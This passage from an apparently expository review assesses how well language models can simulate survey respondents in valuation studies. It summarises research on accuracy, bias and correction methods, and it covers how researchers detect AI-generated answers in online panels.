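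Researchers can give a model more information about each person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides such data on 2,058 Americans, who each answered 500 questions over an average of 2.4 hours. But a model may do little more with a person's other answers than match similar questions. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl had three models predict missing answers in two surveys about new kinds of vehicle. The models mostly beat a simple rule based on how similar the questions were, but in one survey this advantage disappeared when the models had few of the person's answers.

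A third method is fine-tuning, or training the model further on answers from earlier surveys. Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2023), in *Using LLMs for Market Research*, found that models' estimates of WTP for products were sometimes close to human ones but often inaccurate. In one case, which Tigre and Souto (2026) cite in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, GPT-3.5 overstated WTP for a laptop's built-in projector about threefold. Fine-tuning removed much of the error, and the newer GPT-4o came close to the human figure. However, according to *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025), fine-tuning alone gives no statistical guarantee about how much error remains.

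Researchers can instead correct the simulated answers with a small human sample:

corrected mean = mean of all simulated answers + mean of (human answer − simulated answer) in the human sample

Suppose 10,000 simulated taxpayers would pay an average of $130 for the wetland. Researchers then survey 200 real people, who would pay an average of $80. Simulating the same 200 people gives an average of $128, which is $48 too high. Subtracting $48 from $130 gives a corrected mean of $82.

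Whether this improves on the 200 human answers alone depends on r, the correlation between each person's answer and the simulated one. If both sets of answers are equally spread out, the corrected mean has about 2(1 − r) times the variance of the human average, so the correction makes the estimate noisier unless r is above 0.5. Tigre and Souto cite a study in which r was only 0.20, even though the researchers had built the simulations from at least 500 earlier answers per person. Giving the simulated answers less weight avoids the loss, but even the best weight reduces the variance by only r², or 4%, about as much as adding eight respondents would.

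Correcting the overall average can also make the estimate for a subgroup worse, and in one study that Tigre and Souto cite, it increased the bias for women by 58.5%. Their own simulations show that the correction fails when people's decision to respond depends on the answer they would have given. A wetland survey could easily have this problem if people who care little about wetlands ignore the invitation.

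### Tests against human answers

Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar (2025), in *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, tested language models on choice experiments about home heating with 561 people in the UK. Each experiment had six cards with three options each, and the models had to predict the choice on the sixth card. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, was right 47% of the time without any personal information, and adding demographics did not help. With the person's five earlier choices, its accuracy rose to 77%, compared with 60% for a conventional mixed logit model. LLaMA 3.1, Mistral and GPT-3.5 were right at most about 50% of the time with the same five choices.

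The 77% is less impressive than it looks, because someone who has chosen a gas boiler five times will probably choose it again, whatever she thinks about costs and emissions. The simulated choices also favoured low-carbon heating and insulation too much. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), by Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, found a similar bias in 19 of 31 models, which gave more environmentally concerned answers than the average German. A simulated survey about a wetland might therefore overstate support even if the profiles matched the population.

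*Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026), a Stanford study of the least money people would accept to give up digital and traditional goods, also reports that personal information beyond demographics significantly improved predictions. Fine-tuning and looking up relevant records improved them further, but changing the prompting strategy made little difference. Accuracy varied between goods and between demographic groups.

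Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, repeated six published conjoint studies on subjects such as immigration and climate agreements, using five language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) to simulate the respondents. They gave each simulated respondent the demographics of a real participant and the same choices. The models usually got the direction of an attribute's effect right, but the typical error in its size often exceeded 5 percentage points, the size of the median effect in well-known studies of this kind. No model predicted individual choices well enough to pass the researchers' test. Hung and colleagues treat even this performance as an upper bound, because the original results were public and may have been in the models' training data.

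*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, a 2026 audit, tested how well eight models predicted six economic preferences for about 70,000 people in 74 countries. The models' answers matched individuals modestly well, but the match was worse when the researchers compared whole countries. Averaging over a large sample removes random errors but leaves any error that a model makes about everyone in a country.

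The most favourable result comes from Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They asked about 2,900 Americans to choose between pairs of life stories that differed in income, length of life and other features, and gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs before publishing the human results. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, partly because people often contradict themselves. When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first, its implied value for a longer life was about 45% above the human one, and its value for avoiding hardship at work was about 31% below. Neither difference was statistically significant. When it reasoned first, both values were above the human ones, by about 127% and 75%. Giving the model demographics and attitudes did not meaningfully help. These results suggest that a model can learn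 from text roughly how the average person trades money for other things, at least for matters people write about often.

### Small changes that move the implied value

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose hotel rooms for a user and estimated willingness to pay (WTP) from 240 choices. They used human values from a 2015 study of a Hong Kong hotel as a reference, not as the correct answers.

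| Feature (HK$ per night) | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

The prompt described the club's breakfast and evening cocktails at some length. When the researchers removed that description, Llama's value for access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Some of this fall may be reasonable, since the shorter prompt mentions fewer benefits, but it shows how much the result depends on the prompt's wording.

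The user's profile mattered even more. For a business traveller whose company was paying, Gemini's choices implied that club access was worth HK$92,562 a night, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. The figure is so high because WTP is calculated by dividing by the effect of price, and price had almost no influence on the choices. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so the researchers could not estimate WTP. Real students would presumably pay a little more for a much better room.

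### Why a correct average is not enough

In *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (2026), Li and Ji tested whether models that match people's average answers also predict how those answers change. The test used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages about climate change or none. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predicted average belief in climate change to within 1 percentage point. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects on beliefs, policy support and action were off by about 9 points on average. Ordinary regression, which could use the participants' data, was off by about 4.

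Asking the models to reason step by step cut the errors by more than a third, but only for beliefs and policy support. The simulations also overstated how closely people's actions match their beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the participants and 0.39 in GPT's basic simulation, and it rose to 0.75 with step-by-step reasoning.

Valuation depends on exactly this kind of change, because WTP comes from how far support falls as the cost rises. Suppose people and simulated respondents vote on the wetland programme as follows:

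| Cost | People voting yes | Simulated respondents voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 70% | 50% |
| $80 | 45% | 45% |
| $200 | 20% | 40% |

Average support is 45% in both groups, so comparing averages would reveal no error. But the Turnbull lower bound on mean WTP is $65 for the people and $85 for the simulated respondents, while median WTP is between $20 and $80 for the people and $20 for the simulated respondents. The simulation therefore makes the programme look better in a cost-benefit analysis and worse in a referendum. A scope test needs a similar check, because a model can give the right value for 300 hectares and still be wrong about how much 200 more would add.

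Alexander and Kling (2026) tested models on cost and scope in *Validity Without Ground Truth*. They used a published survey about water quality in which the cost was an annual tax for five years. Each model advised a household how to vote, so the study tested the models' advice and only indirectly their ability to imitate people.

Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote in all 600 of its first-round answers for a household earning $75,000, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. Yet its median answers to an open-ended question about a household earning $100,000 were between $575 and $1,650. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed a version of the scope test. In five of eight comparisons, they gave a lower value for improving a whole region than for improving the local watershed inside it.

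The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test of cost, scope and income that the researchers could score. But their implied WTP was about four and six times the human average. For a one-step improvement in the local watershed, it was $1,155 and $1,623 a year, compared with $316 in the human survey. Alexander and Kling write that "Consistency is not accuracy." A model could pass these tests by applying a rule of thumb, such as recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it for distant places.

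The improvement from Haiku to Sonnet 5 is a reason not to judge simulated respondents by the older models that many of these studies used. Hung and colleagues avoided the most advanced models because they cost more and their long reasoning might not resemble the quick choices people make. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra are the newest models named in any of these tests, and developers have since released stronger ones.

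### When the benchmark is another survey

Researchers who simulate demand for heat pumps can later compare their results with actual purchases, but even in such cases few have done so. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, argue that most studies check simulated answers only against what people say, and that matching what people say does not show that a model can predict what they do. Some of the authors work for a company that simulates survey respondents, so they have little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

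For the remote wetland, the stronger comparison is impossible because the only benchmark is another survey. If people say $80 when they would pay $50, a perfect simulation of their answers will also give $80. Correcting the model with a human sample will not remove this error, because it only brings the simulated average closer to what people say. Similarly, when Sonnet 5's answers imply four times the human average, the gap does not show how far either figure is from true WTP.

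A simulated respondent also has no money or other interest at stake, so the theory of when respondents benefit from answering truthfully does not apply. And if people work out what a wetland is worth to them only when someone asks, the training text may contain little for a model to learn from. GPT-5.4's relative success with life stories may not extend to a place that hardly anyone has written about.

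### Using simulations before the survey

Simulation is easier to justify when people will still answer the final questionnaire. The 2026 global audit suggests using models to generate hypotheses and diagnose problems in a study's design, and Hung and colleagues suggest simulated pilots. In the wetland survey, a researcher could use a simulated pilot to look for details missing from the description, or for cards on which one programme is better in every way.

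She could also use a model's rough weights instead of a pilot survey's to choose the cards for a choice experiment. Poor weights would make the estimates less precise, but the values would still come from people's choices. She should be more careful about using a model to set the range of costs, because the range can influence people's answers.

Simulated pilots cannot replace focus groups, partly because a capable model may understand a question that confuses people. A researcher who tested Hammitt and Graham's airbag survey only on a model would probably not discover how many people struggled to understand the small risks it described.

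### Automated answers in online surveys

Language models can also enter a survey without the researcher's knowledge, when a paid online participant uses one to fill in the answers. Abdel Haq and colleagues checked for this among people they recruited through the survey platform Prolific in March and April 2025. Early in the survey, they told participants how to answer a much later question, an instruction that an AI agent had consistently failed to follow in their trials. They also included a question that was invisible on the screen but readable by a program, and looked for response times that varied too little.

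The researchers excluded 696 of the 3,746 completed surveys. Most of the excluded respondents had answered too quickly, and 15% had failed the checks for AI use. That 15% is about 100 surveys, or 3% of all those completed. The true share of AI responses could be higher if some programs passed the checks, or lower if some inattentive people failed them.

Automated answers could distort a valuation survey even if they made up only 3% of responses. Suppose genuine answers give a Turnbull bound of $65, and 3% of respondents are programs that answer yes at any cost, as Haiku did. The bound rises to $69 if the highest cost in the survey is $200, and to $153 if it is $3,000. Excluding automated answers therefore matters most in surveys that use very high costs to find out where support ends.

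Simulated respondents can also look more accurate than they are if some of the "human" answers in a benchmark came from a language model. Another model may match those answers because the two models are similar, and a correction based on that sample will also be wrong.
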